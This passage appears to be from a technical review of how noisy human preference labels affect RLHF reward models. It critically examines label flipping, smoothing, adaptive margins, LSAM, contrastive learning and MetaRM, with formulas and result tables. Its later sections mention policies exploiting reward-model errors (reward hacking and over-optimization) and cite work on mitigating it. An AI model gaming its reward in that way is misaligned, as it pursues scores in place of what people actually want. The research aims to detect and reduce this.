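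The 39 percent doesn't contradict the Fudan group's 25 percent, because Pan and colleagues score each answer separately and count 321,600 samples, about twice the number of pairs. An annotator who picks the better of two bad answers makes a correct comparison, but the chosen answer may look mislabelled when scored alone. In PKU-SafeRLHF, for example, the same GPT-4o-mini filter that examined HH-RLHF found 82 percent of the chosen answers unsafe, since annotators had marked the safer answer, which was not necessarily safe.

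In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared preference strength with other ways of finding bad labels. They trained eight reward models on each dataset, ranked the pairs by average gap, and removed the lowest 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, reporting whichever share worked best. They also tried removing every pair on which most of six publicly available reward models disagreed with the label and, separately, every pair on which GPT-4o did. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the remaining pairs with direct preference optimization. The table shows the average score that a separate reward model assigned to the resulting models' answers.

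| Dataset | No removal | Preference strength | Six outside reward models | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 6.33 | 7.29 | 6.11 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 | 4.19 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.48 | 8.48 | 6.93 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.53 | 6.83 | 5.66 |

Removing the weakest pairs helped on HH-RLHF, the dataset for which the Fudan group designed the measure, made almost no difference on HelpSteer2, and hurt on UltraFeedback. Using the outside models worked better on all four datasets. That fits the argument that models trained on a dataset can't detect its systematic errors, though the reward model that scored the answers may also favor the same kinds of answers as the outside models. The two methods were close on HH-RLHF when GPT-4o was the judge. It rated the new model at least as good as one trained on all the data in 68 and 70.5 percent of comparisons.

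A higher score after removal also doesn't prove that the removed labels were wrong. On HH-RLHF, Yeh and Li ignored the labels and kept only the 6,000 prompts that a tagging model had given the most tags. This scored 6.72, which was better than removing the pairs with the lowest preference strength.

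## Flipping, smoothing and margins for noisy preference labels

The simplest response to a doubtful label is to remove the pair, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists data filtering and selection among the promising remedies for noisy annotation. But the reward model then learns nothing from that pair, even if only the label was wrong. Wang and colleagues kept the doubtful pairs in HH-RLHF and used preference strength, the average score gap across their ten reward models, to change how each pair counts in training. They had also tried traditional methods for learning from noisy labels, which typically treat every label as equally likely to be wrong. That assumption doesn't suit preference data, where labels on close pairs are much less reliable than labels on obvious ones.

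Flipping, smoothing and margins all modify the ordinary loss on a preference pair, $-\log\sigma(d)$, where $d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$ is the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

### Flipping the weakest labels

Flipping swaps the chosen and rejected answers, so the loss becomes $-\log\sigma(-d)$. Reward models trained on either of the two weakest tenths of the data did worse than chance on the validation set. When the group flipped those labels and retrained, accuracy rose clearly. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up to the second report, describes the result as comparable to training on normal data.

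The improvement was bound to happen, though the second report takes it as further confirmation that the labels are noisy. If one reward model's scores are the exact negatives of another's, its loss on the flipped labels equals the other's loss on the original ones. So if a run trained on the original labels ends at 40 percent accuracy, a matching run with negated scores, trained on the flipped labels, ends at 60 percent on the same test set.

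Flipping labels inside the full training set is a better test, because the model then has to learn the flipped pairs together with the rest. When the group flipped the weakest tenth of pairs, accuracy rose faster and stayed steadier than with the original labels. The reward model's predicted probabilities also settled near 0 or 1 after about 5,000 steps, versus 10,000 for the baseline, as one would expect if fewer labels contradicted each other.

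Flipping labels helps only where most of them are wrong. By GPT-4's judgement, flipping the 500 validation pairs with the lowest preference strength would correct 418 labels and make 82 wrong. Flipping the 500 pairs with a strength near zero would correct 228 and make 272 wrong.

### Smoothing labels instead of reversing them

Label smoothing replaces a certain label with a probable one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LS}} = -(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(d) - \alpha\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

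With $\alpha = 0$ the smoothed loss is the ordinary loss, and with $\alpha = 1$ it is the loss with the label flipped. Its slope with respect to the gap $d$ is $\sigma(d) - (1-\alpha)$, so the loss is lowest when the reward model gives the chosen answer a probability of $1-\alpha$. That happens at a gap of about 2.9 for $\alpha = 0.05$ and about 1.4 for $\alpha = 0.2$. The ordinary loss has no minimum at any finite gap, so continued training on a wrong label keeps widening the gap in the wrong direction.

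The follow-up is inconsistent about which answer $\alpha$ weights. In the formula above, it weights the rejected answer. But the group used $\alpha = 0.8$ for the strongest tenth of the data, which under that formula would teach the model to prefer the wrong answer in the most obvious pairs. There, $\alpha$ must be the weight on the chosen answer, as it is in a later formula in the same paper. It is therefore unclear whether the values 0.05 and 0.2, which the group applied to the weakest tenth, amount to mild smoothing or something close to a full flip.

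### The adaptive margin and its misprinted loss

The adaptive margin requires the reward model to separate two answers by more when the preference between them is strong. The second report prints the loss for one pair as

$$-\big[\log\sigma(d) - \hat\mu\big],$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the preference strength. This can't work as printed. The group computes $\hat\mu$ before training starts, so it is a constant, and adding a constant to a loss doesn't change its gradient. The follow-up repeats the formula and explains that larger margins lead to larger losses and so to larger score differences, but a larger loss changes training only if its slope changes too.

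In the working form, the margin is inside the sigmoid:

$$-\log\sigma(d - \hat\mu).$$

Take a pair with a gap of 1 and a margin of 2.

| Loss | Value | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin as printed | 2.31 | 0.27 |
| Margin inside the sigmoid | 1.31 | 0.73 |

Wang and colleagues credit the idea of a margin to Meta's report on Llama 2, whose loss puts the margin inside the sigmoid and bases it on annotators' ratings of how much better one answer was. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because in the follow-up a policy trained with a margin-only reward model beat the ordinary one on 65 of 100 Reddit summaries and lost on 25, which would be surprising if the margin had no effect. The README of *MOSS-RLHF* explains how to launch the reward-model training script but doesn't state the loss, so anyone reusing the code should check where it subtracts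 the margin.

Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes another option, a reward trainer that accepts a margin column in the dataset. The mean gap in the Fudan group's annotated data could fill that column. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned* lists this gap for each pair, along with the standard deviation and the separate scores from each reward model.

The working form of the margin loss gives doubtful labels a smaller gradient than strong ones at the same gap. For a pair with a strength of −2 and a current gap of 0, the margin reduces the gradient from 0.5 to 0.12. The gradient's direction doesn't change, so the model still learns a wrong label, but more slowly. This matches the follow-up's remark that accuracy can still decline late in training with a margin alone.

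With enough data, the margin might do little except widen the gaps between scores. Suppose 73 percent of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the ten reward models have learned this exactly, so the margin is 1 when the label favours A and −1 when it favours B. If $d$ is A's score minus B's, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d-1) = 0.73$, so $d$ is about 2, twice the gap under the ordinary loss. The ranking of the answers is the same, and PPO-max's reward normalization would cancel much of the widening. Any gain in accuracy must therefore come from how the model learns on limited data.

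### Which data each correction helps

The group tested smoothing and margins on separate tenths of the training data.

| Training data | Smoothing alone | Margin alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest tenth, with flipped labels | Weaker than both together | Weaker than both together | Best |
| Fourth-weakest tenth | Almost no effect | Slight gain | Not reported |
| Strongest tenth | Clear gain, then some decline | Small gain | Best |

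The strongest pairs benefited from smoothing even though their labels are the most reliable. Without smoothing, the training loss on these pairs quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose, which is consistent with the model having learned only their simple patterns. Smoothing keeps the training loss above zero. With a target probability of 0.8, for example, it can't fall below 0.50, so the model can't keep reducing it by becoming more certain of an easy rule. A margin adds little on these pairs because their reward gaps are already wide.

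The two reports also combine the methods on the full dataset. One combination flips the weakest labels and then adds margins to all pairs. For the other, the second report smooths the labels of pairs with negative strength and adds margins to all pairs. The follow-up replaces this second combination with a single loss, LSAM (label smoothing using adaptive margin):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LSAM}} = -\sigma(\hat\mu)\log\sigma(d) - \big(1-\sigma(\hat\mu)\big)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big).$$

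The loss is lowest when the gap equals the preference strength. A pair with a strength of 3 has a target probability of 0.95. The pair about studying for a test has a strength of −5.86 and a target of 0.003, which almost flips its label.

The annotator's label has no direct effect on this loss, because swapping the two answers changes the sign of both $d$ and $\hat\mu$ and leaves the loss the same. LSAM therefore trains one reward model to imitate the average of ten others, a technique usually called distillation. The new model will also copy any bias the ten share.

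### Accuracy on three validation sets

The original validation set has the same kind of noise as the training set, so a model can score well on it by learning the annotators' mistakes. To detect this, Wang and colleagues used three versions of the validation set: one with the original labels, one with GPT-4's labels for the same pairs, and one with only the pairs where the two labels agreed.

On the set with the original labels, the baseline reward model's accuracy peaked at around 4,500 steps and then fell. Its peak was higher than that of the denoising methods (those that flip or smooth labels), but not on the other two sets. The follow-up reports that the baseline's accuracy declined after its peak on all three. The margin-only model followed a similar path with a smaller drop, while the denoising methods held steady throughout.

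The training set has 151,000 pairs, so one pass at a batch size of 32 takes about 4,700 steps. The baseline's accuracy therefore peaked near the end of the first pass and fell once training started repeating labels. Training for one pass avoids most of this decline without training ten extra reward models. The group stopped after one pass when it trained reward models for PPO, so the late decline can't explain any differences between the resulting policies.

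The differences in accuracy are small. The follow-up's accuracy plots span about 66 to 71 percent for the original labels, 66 to 70 for GPT-4's labels, and 78 to 82 for the agreed ones. These ranges allow a rough estimate of how often GPT-4 agreed with the annotators, because a reward model matches exactly one of them on any pair where their labels differ. If the accuracies are in the middle of each range, at 68.5, 68 and 80 percent, GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on about 61 percent of pairs. So GPT-4 would change nearly four labels in ten, many more than the quarter of training pairs with negative strength, and its labels are a doubtful standard for close pairs.

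Wang and colleagues also split the validation set into 20 parts by preference strength and found that the methods differed mainly on the ambiguous and probably mislabelled pairs, where the choice of standard matters most.

### PPO without a KL penalty

The group removed the KL penalty from every run to expose the effect of each reward model on PPO. It trained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policies for 2,000 iterations with a batch size of 32. Because the reward models score on different scales, the group compared KL divergence and perplexity instead of reward.

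The KL divergence rose sharply late in training and fluctuated with the baseline and margin-only reward models, but grew in a roughly straight line with the three denoising methods. Perplexity also fluctuated late in training with the first two reward models and stayed fairly steady with the others. The margin-only result suggests that wrong labels caused the instability and that wider score gaps didn't fix it.

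The first report called the KL penalty critical, while the second describes PPO as highly stable without it. Both findings can hold if much of the penalty's value comes from compensating for errors in the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory supports this reading, since its ideal penalty shrinks as the training reward gets closer to the true one.

The penalty also preserves variety. Without it, the best possible policy for any reward model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. If the reward were exact, that answer would be a good one, but the policy would still give no others.

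The runs also don't rule out a later collapse. They lasted 2,000 iterations, while the first report used 10,000 steps to demonstrate PPO-max's stability. If KL divergence from the SFT model kept rising linearly at the same rate, it would be five times as high after 10,000 iterations.

A direct test would train policies with noisy and denoised reward models, each with and without the penalty, over several seeds. The second report varied only the reward model, and the first varied the penalty on older LLaMA models with mainly Chinese data. The evidence supports using a weaker penalty with a better reward model, but it doesn't support dropping the penalty in long runs. The group kept a penalty of 0.05 in the second report's meta-learning experiments.

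### GPT-4's verdicts on the policies

GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the SFT model and with a policy trained against the baseline reward model, using 100 helpfulness prompts and 100 harmlessness prompts. The harmlessness prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, in which people try to provoke harmful answers. The policies improved more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels on harmful prompts were noisier, and that the two goals may conflict during training.

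The second report shows these results only in a chart. The follow-up gives numbers for a similar set of models and adds MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions that a language model grades out of 10. The first three columns show how often each policy won and lost against ordinary RLHF. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Reward model | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Reddit summaries | MT-Bench | Average answer length (tokens) |
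|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | 5.82 | 338 |
| Margin | 22–6 | 21–21 | 65–25 | 6.11 | 356 |
| Flipping | 66–10 | 20–20 | 53–42 | 6.22 | 364 |
| Flipping and margin | 59–6 | 28–16 | 67–25 | 6.27 | 366 |
| LSAM | 69–7 | 24–16 | 64–28 | 6.32 | 386 |

The answer lengths come from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, where the four methods won 52 to 55.3 percent of comparisons with ordinary RLHF.

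On harmlessness, the three methods that correct labels lead ordinary RLHF by more than 50 points, far more than chance could produce with 100 prompts. None of the helpfulness results reliably shows a gain. The largest lead, 12 points for flipping with a margin, is slightly less than two standard errors, and two of the methods tie with ordinary RLHF.

The summarization results fit the idea that flipping helps most where labels are noisiest. About 15 percent of the summarization pairs had a negative strength, compared with 25 percent in HH-RLHF. Flipping alone gave only a modest lead on summaries, while margins worked much better.

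Answers also grew longer with every method, by 14 percent with LSAM. GPT-4 was instructed to ignore length when judging, but it may still have favored longer answers. Since LSAM copies the ten original models, part of its gain could come from a bias toward length that those models share with GPT-4.

The printed examples show that denoising can improve answers to harmlessness prompts without simply adding refusals. When a homeless user wanted to live in a Walmart, the baseline policy said only that it was an AI and couldn't answer. The policy trained with smoothing and margins advised against it and suggested local organizations that provide shelter. A helpfulness example is less convincing. When asked whether it is legal to put nails into a bat in Florida, the SFT model said that making such weapons is generally legal, and the denoised policy said that it generally isn't. The report presents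 the second answer as better without checking the law.

The follow-up acknowledges that the group tested only 7-billion-parameter models and lacked clean preference data, and that training several models to estimate preference strength takes more compute. The second report calls its own evaluation incomplete and less than rigorous.

### Later margins and weights

Later methods try to rely less on a fixed estimate of preference strength when setting margins or weights. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* argues that many adaptive margins either assume accurate preference scores, which people find hard to give, or rely on noisy ratings. The Fudan margin doesn't need human ratings, but it depends on ten models trained on the same noisy labels.

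*APLOT* (2025) recalculates the margins during training, based on how similar the two answers are in meaning and the score difference the model currently predicts. It combines the two using optimal transport, a mathematical method for optimally matching two distributions. Its margins focus training on the harder pairs, whereas the Fudan margin is largest for the pairs that are easiest to tell apart. The paper reports better results than several existing techniques, both on familiar data and on new kinds. Focusing on hard pairs is risky with data like HH-RLHF, where a pair can look hard only because its label is wrong.

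*DORM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each pair a weight, so a doubtful pair can count for less without having its label reversed. The initial weights depend on the models' uncertainty and disagreement, which resembles the Fudan group's use of ten models. The method then alternates between training the reward model and adjusting the weights to improve its performance on validation data. With 50,000 samples, a 12-billion-parameter reward model trained this way reached 90.5 percent accuracy on RewardBench, and language models trained with the method won 61.2 percent of comparisons against baseline methods.

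Tuning weights this way requires a validation set that is cleaner than the training data. In the Fudan experiments, the baseline had the highest peak on the original HH-RLHF validation labels because it had learned the annotators' mistakes. Weights tuned on those labels could favour the same mistakes.

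## Reward models for changed outputs: contrastive learning and MetaRM

Correcting labels makes a reward model more accurate on answers like those in its training data. But PPO changes the policy, so the reward model must score text unlike what the annotators compared. Meta dealt with this for Llama 2 by repeatedly collecting new comparisons, which takes time and money. Wang and colleagues tried to prepare the reward model for such text without new labels, using contrastive learning and a method they call MetaRM.

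Dou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *MetaRM*, a separate paper from the same group, measured the problem during PPO. They sampled two answers from the policy for each of 1,000 prompts and computed the gap between the two reward scores. The variance of the gaps fell during training, and they concluded that the reward model was losing its ability to tell answers apart. But the variance could also fall because PPO tends to make a policy more predictable. Its two answers to a prompt then become more alike, and even a perfect reward model would score them closer together.

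Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give a firmer argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If a reward model can't reproduce human judgement everywhere, training finds the best fit to the answers in its training data, and different answers would need a different fit. Even unlimited labels on the old answers would not remove this mismatch. Suppose people like answers of about 200 words, and the reward model can only reward or penalize length. If the SFT model mostly writes shorter answers, the reward model learns that longer is better, and it will keep rewarding length after the policy's answers exceed 200 words.

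### Contrastive learning

Wang and colleagues plotted a reward model's features for chosen and rejected answers, meaning the numbers it computes just before its final scoring layer. The two groups overlapped heavily, which the researchers took as a sign that the model misses subtle differences. This is weak evidence because the plot used t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and distorts distances. The score also depends on only one direction in the feature space, and answers can differ along it even if they overlap on the plot.

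Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar features to two versions of the same item and dissimilar features to different items. The group made the two versions by passing each text through the reward model twice with dropout, which switched off a random 5 percent of the network's units each time and so produced slightly different features.

It borrowed two contrastive losses from earlier work. SimCSE compares each text with the others in its batch. If $h_i$ and $h'_i$ are the two feature vectors of text $i$, its loss is

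$$\ell_i = -\log\frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h'_i)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\mathrm{sim}(h_i,h'_j)/\tau}},$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. Take a batch of four with $\tau = 0.05$, and a text whose similarity is 0.9 with its own copy and 0.85 with each of the other three. The loss is 0.74. If the other similarities fall to 0.7, the loss drops to 0.05.

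SwAV groups features into clusters, each represented by a reference vector called a prototype. It computes how strongly each version of a text belongs to each prototype, then trains the network to predict one version's cluster from the other version's features. This avoids comparing every text with every other.

The group applied both losses to the features of the answers and, separately, to the difference between the features of the chosen and rejected answers. The differences are more directly relevant to the reward model, because its final layer is linear and the score gap depends only on them. In each case, the group added the contrastive loss to the preference loss with a weight between 0.1 and 1.

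The contrastive loss does not use the annotators' choices, so it can move two answers apart in feature space but cannot determine which should score higher. It separates equally good answers just as readily as answers of different quality.

When the group ran PPO without a KL penalty, the contrastive reward models gave steadier rewards than the ordinary one, and GPT-4 rated the resulting policies slightly better. SimCSE applied to the answers did best overall. The report shows these results only in charts, and with only 100 prompts of each kind, the slight gains could be due to chance. The contrastive reward models also trained on batches of 16 while the others used 32, so they took twice as many steps in one pass through the data. Even a real gain may therefore not have come from the contrastive loss.

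### How MetaRM trains the reward model

MetaRM uses text from the changed policy directly. It keeps the old preference pairs and adds unlabelled answers that the current policy writes, several for each prompt. Write $\psi$ for the reward model's parameters and $s_1,\dots,s_k$ for the policy's answers to prompt $x$. The difference score is

$$J(\psi) = \frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=i+1}^{k}\sigma\big(|r_\psi(x,s_i)-r_\psi(x,s_j)|\big).$$

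For three answers, the difference score is 0.33 when all the rewards are equal, and it is always below 0.67. Rewards of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5 give a score of 0.39, and rewards of 1, 2 and 4 give 0.57.

Each training step then goes as follows.

1. Take a batch of preference pairs and a batch of the policy's answers.
2. Compute $J$ on the policy's answers and take a trial step that raises it: $\psi' = \psi + \zeta\,\nabla J(\psi)$, where $\zeta$ is the size of the step.
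3. Compute the ordinary preference loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the preference pairs, using the trial parameters $\psi'$.
4. Apply the gradient of that loss to the original parameters: $\psi \leftarrow \psi - \nu\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi')$, where $\nu$ is the learning rate.

MetaRM then discards the trial parameters, so the difference score affects the saved model only by changing the parameters at which MetaRM measures the preference loss.

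After training a reward model this way, the group ran PPO with it, sampled answers from the new policy, and trained the next reward model on the same labels. The group calls this cycle iterated RLHF.

### The sign of the dot product

Wang and colleagues justify the method with a first-order expansion. For a small trial step,

$$\mathcal{L}(\psi') \approx \mathcal{L}(\psi) + \zeta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(\psi)\cdot\nabla J(\psi).$$

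The MetaRM paper argues that the dot product of $\nabla\mathcal{L}$ and $\nabla J$ is greater when lowering the preference loss and raising the difference score require similar changes to the model, and that the model learns more from such pairs. The sign is wrong, because the preference loss falls in the direction $-\nabla\mathcal{L}$. When that direction matches $\nabla J$, the dot product is negative.

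Training minimizes the whole expression, so it favours parameters at which the two directions agree. But at least when the trial step changes the scores without changing the features behind them, it gives smaller gradients to pairs whose labels agree with it and larger gradients to pairs whose labels conflict with it. When the step widens a pair's gap in the direction of its label, the pair's loss falls and the slope of the loss shrinks.

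Suppose the reward model has one parameter, the points it gives for extra detail, and 73 percent of annotators prefer the more detailed of two answers. Ordinary training settles at 1 point. If every trial step adds 0.5, a saved value of 1 becomes a trial value of 1.5. This shrinks the slope on pairs that favour detail from 0.27 to 0.18 and raises it on the other pairs from 0.73 to 0.82, so the updates lower the saved parameter until it settles at 0.5, where the trial value is 1. The saved model then separates detailed answers from plain ones half as strongly as an ordinary reward model would.

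A real reward model is not this simple, and the group trained for only one pass, so the effect may differ in practice. Wang and colleagues did measure wider score gaps after MetaRM. But their expansion doesn't explain that result. (It also treats a matrix that depends on $\psi$ as a constant, which causes an error of the same order as the dot-product term.)

### Results over several rounds

The group again trained Llama 2 policies, this time with a KL penalty and rewards clipped at 0.8. The table shows how often each round's policy won and lost against the SFT model on 100 prompts; the rest were ties.

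| Task and judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-4 | 44–12 | 65–4 | 69–3 | 64–5 | – |
| Harmlessness, people | 48–20 | 63–9 | 72–6 | 68–5 | – |
| Helpfulness, GPT-4 | 39–9 | 62–5 | 73–4 | 67–6 | – |
| Helpfulness, people | 44–17 | 65–8 | 69–2 | 65–12 | – |
| Summaries, GPT-4 | 51–38 | 55–30 | 67–19 | 78–17 | 72–20 |
| Summaries, people | 54–30 | 57–31 | 63–22 | 77–16 | 69–19 |

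Wins peaked in round three on dialogue and in round four on summaries. They then dropped by 4 to 8 points, with a standard error of about 6 or 7 on each difference, so no single drop is convincing. But wins fell on all three tasks with both judges. On HH-RLHF, the reward kept growing in round four while perplexity fluctuated, and the group concluded that reward was no longer a reliable guide. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed GPT-4 or people to tell when to stop.

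For its main comparison, the group used MetaRM's best round on each task. GPT-4 preferred MetaRM to vanilla PPO by 54–15 on harmlessness, 65–5 on helpfulness and 62–31 on summaries, and human judges gave similar verdicts. Dou and colleagues also compared MetaRM with direct preference optimization, and GPT-4 preferred MetaRM by 49–35, 58–7 and 59–35 on the same tasks. Choosing the best round after seeing the results inflates MetaRM's scores a little, but not enough to explain its leads over vanilla PPO.

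A more important problem is that neither paper reports several rounds of PPO with an ordinary reward model, so additional training may account for part of MetaRM's gain. In round one, MetaRM's reward curve almost coincided with that of vanilla PPO, which Dou and colleagues expected because the policy's outputs still matched the preference data. The comparison therefore appears to be between three or four rounds of training with MetaRM and one round without it.

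The prompts given to GPT-4 are another weakness. Both papers print a prompt for judging summaries that asks about potential harm and doesn't mention accuracy. For dialogue, the two papers print different prompts but report identical results.

The group also tested MetaRM on prompts outside HH-RLHF, with helpfulness prompts from Oasst1 and harmlessness prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The reward model was trained on HH-RLHF labels and had only unlabelled answers to the new prompts. MetaRM again beat the SFT model and vanilla PPO, with slightly lower win rates than on HH-RLHF prompts. The results appear only in a chart.

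### Whether wider gaps are more accurate

The trial step widens the score gap between two answers whichever one is ahead, and it has the strongest effect when the scores are nearly equal, because the slope of $\sigma(|d|)$ is steepest near zero. If the reward model slightly prefers the worse answer, the step enlarges the mistake, and only the old preference pairs can correct it.

The group's best evidence that wide gaps are trustworthy is that GPT-4 agreed with the annotators more often on pairs with greater preference strength. But those pairs came from HH-RLHF, and the gaps came from reward models that weren't trained to widen them. Dou and colleagues also found that MetaRM was about as accurate as ordinary training on the HH-RLHF validation set. That suggests the method does no harm on familiar text, but it doesn't show how accurate MetaRM is on the policy's new answers. Neither paper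 reports a direct test, in which people would label pairs of answers from a later policy and the researchers would count how often each reward model scored the better one higher.

*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) lists label smoothing among the remedies for reward models that overfit and generalize poorly. The second Fudan report recommends smoothing for strong preferences and MetaRM for new text, but does not test them together.

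### Group-invariant learning

In an earlier paper from the Fudan group, *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023) changed how the policy is trained but not the reward model. They argue that PPO gets quick rewards on easy data and neglects hard cases. They gave the critic a classifier that splits answers into the two groups whose average returns differ most. The policy then maximizes its average return minus a penalty on the variance between the groups.

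Suppose a policy has average returns of 1.0 and 0.2 on two equally large groups. The overall average is 0.6 and the variance is 0.16, so with a penalty weight of 1 the objective is 0.44. A second policy with returns of 0.7 and 0.4 has a lower average, 0.55, but its variance is only about 0.02, so its objective is 0.53 and training favors it.

The method also multiplies the KL penalty by the probability that an answer belongs to the high-scoring group. Easy answers therefore get nearly the full penalty, while hard ones have more room to change. This is risky if the reward model wrongly gives answers low scores, because the policy then has more freedom where the reward is wrong. The second report's caption for MetaRM's training curves mentions a "dynamic KL penalty", which seems to be left over from this paper.

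| Version, against PPO with a fixed KL penalty | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 40.4–25.9 | 29.5–6.7 | 34.1–17.7 |
| Without the variance penalty | 31.1–30.1 | 23.4–19.5 | 29.3–24.4 |
| Without the variable KL penalty | 35.2–28.5 | 24.6–9.2 | 31.3–22.9 |

The numbers are GPT-4's win and loss percentages. Most of the gain came from the variance penalty, and the variable KL penalty did little by itself. Direct preference optimization tied with the full method on harmlessness.

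The method lost to PPO without a KL penalty in 12.8 percent of comparisons on new summarization data (news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail), compared with 32.2 percent on the Reddit data. This suggests some benefit on unfamiliar text, although the reward model was no better at judging such text.

### Reweighting old labels and collecting new ones

Ackermann and colleagues also reuse old labels, but they give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write. In theory, the weight on a pair is

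$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)\,\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w|x)\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l|x)}.$$

If the policy is twice as likely as the SFT model to write each answer in a pair, that pair gets a weight of four. Unlike MetaRM, this method never trains the reward model to enlarge differences between unlabelled answers. But the weights become extreme for long texts. An answer whose 200 tokens are each 5 percent more likely is about 17,000 times as likely overall. Ackermann and colleagues therefore raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that the policy is a million times less likely to write then keeps 98.6 percent of its weight, so the correction is far weaker in their experiments than in their theory.

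They retrained the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and measured the KL penalty from the previous stage's policy instead of the SFT model. On Reddit summaries with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, a gold-standard reward model scored the policy's summaries above the reference summaries 73.6 percent of the time, compared with 62.9 percent for PPO. In a separate single-seed test, PPO scored 59.6 percent, PPO with only the new KL reference scored 67.5 percent, and the full method scored 71.7 percent. About two thirds of the gain in that test came from letting the policy move further from the SFT model. Part of MetaRM's improvement over several rounds could have the same cause.

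The same experiments included RLP-SPG, which retrains the reward model on the current policy's answers using synthetic labels. It did worse than PPO on summaries with both language models tested (57.1 against 62.9 percent and 72.8 against 80.5 percent), so retraining on new text without reliable labels doesn't always help.

Other researchers adapt the reward model during PPO. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) uses the current policy's answers to do this and reports faster training and a higher true reward. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* adjusts the reward model to changes in the policy's hidden states, so the policy has no fixed scoring pattern to exploit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) instead models uncertainty within a single reward model, partly to avoid the computation that ensembles require,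 and reports better results under distribution shift.

Collecting new preference labels is the more direct remedy. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives an error bound that can shrink when developers collect preference data closer to the policy's current outputs, but it doesn't calculate how many labels they need.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested repeated labelling over four rounds, mostly with eight random seeds. The policy had 410 million parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter gold-standard reward model supplied the labels. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best, but gains still levelled off after three rounds and some over-optimization remained after four. Missing labels therefore may not have caused the similar plateau in MetaRM's results.

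Results also depended on where each round started, and restarting from the SFT model was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round couldn't recover once they had over-optimized, and their average gold score didn't rise above zero in rounds three and four. If MetaRM's rounds also continue from the previous policy, a reward model error that the policy exploits in one round could carry over into the next.
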